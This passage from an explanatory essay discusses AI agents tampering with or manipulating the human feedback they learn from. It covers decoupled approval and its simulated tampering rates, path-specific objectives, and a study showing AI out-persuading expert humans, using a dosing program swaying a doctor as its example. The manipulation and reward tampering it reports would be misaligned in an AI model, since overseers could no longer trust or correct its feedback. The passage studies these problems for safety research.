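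The proof requires tampering to change the scores of all possible questions by the same amount. This doesn't hold for a doctor who starts from yesterday's dose. Suppose she normally scores "repeat the dose" at 2 and "raise the dose" at 0, but seeing the program raise the dose adds 5 to her score for raising and nothing to her score for repeating. If the program raises the dose half the time, raising averages 2.5 and repeating still averages 2, so the program learns to raise the dose. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

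Another problem arises the next day, because the higher dose is then part of the patient's state and the theory treats the doctor's opinion in that state as correct, whatever led her to it.

Decoupled approval was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks. A standard agent tampered with them in 78% of episodes, an agent that learned from approval without decoupling in 18%, and one with decoupling in 6%. An agent whose training feedback couldn't be changed also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. That agent had nothing to gain from moving them, so decoupling seems to have removed the deliberate tampering and left only accidental contact.

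A program computed the approval in these experiments, and no human took part. Uesato and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's actions influence the demonstrator it imitates. Their method also needs feedback on every step, whereas the theorems about mentors require the agent's questions to become rare.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method that includes decoupled approval and frozen models of a person's preferences as special cases. The designer first marks part of the world, such as a doctor's judgment, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. The agent then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. This *path-specific objective* counts all the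 effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. Under a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

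Similarly, a program with this objective would have no reason to raise the dose just to make the doctor easier to persuade. It may still raise the dose because the patient seems to be improving. If that changes the doctor's judgment, the program will act on the new judgment. The pessimistic agent also had no incentive to push the doctor into harming the patient, but the dose still reached 25.5 mg.

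Farquhar and colleagues state that a path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In a simulated recommendation system, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this change in their preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The doctor who starts from yesterday's dose isn't stable either, since any increase changes her next answer.

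The method also requires an estimate of how the mentor's judgment would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method is meant to separate. A designer would need a simulation of the doctor or further assumptions about her.

So neither method makes the mentor's answers independent of what the agent has done. Either could be combined with a blinded doctor or a written protocol, which also limit accidental influence.

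### How far AI systems can change people's judgment

If an agent can write freely to its mentor, its influence depends partly on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It is a preprint from June that has since been revised. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

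The AI systems moved people's views about 13 points towards the position they argued for, compared with a chat about something else. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

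The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of claims predicted the change in people's views better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were false.

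When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that a mentor's judgment may largely recover if the agent stops trying to change it. The finding may not apply to a mentor who hears from an agent every week, since they did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

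These results make it hard to assume that a mentor who talks freely with an agent will give the same answer to the same case whatever the agent writes. They don't measure how much a doctor's answer would change on a question in her own field, where she has training and is responsible for the outcome. The participants were online volunteers who discussed political opinions with strangers. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0.

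The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments provide evidence about deliberate influence but little about how much an agent changes its mentor's mind when it is only trying to do its job. Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives leave this accidental influence in place.

Limiting the length of an agent's messages would probably reduce its influence, but even the restricted AI systems moved people's views by nearly 10 points. A hospital could go further and let the program send only a form with the blood reading, the patient's weight and the proposed dose. The program would then have little room to persuade the doctor, but she would also lose the explanations that Kosoy's diary was meant to give her, and might not understand the plan she was supposed to judge.
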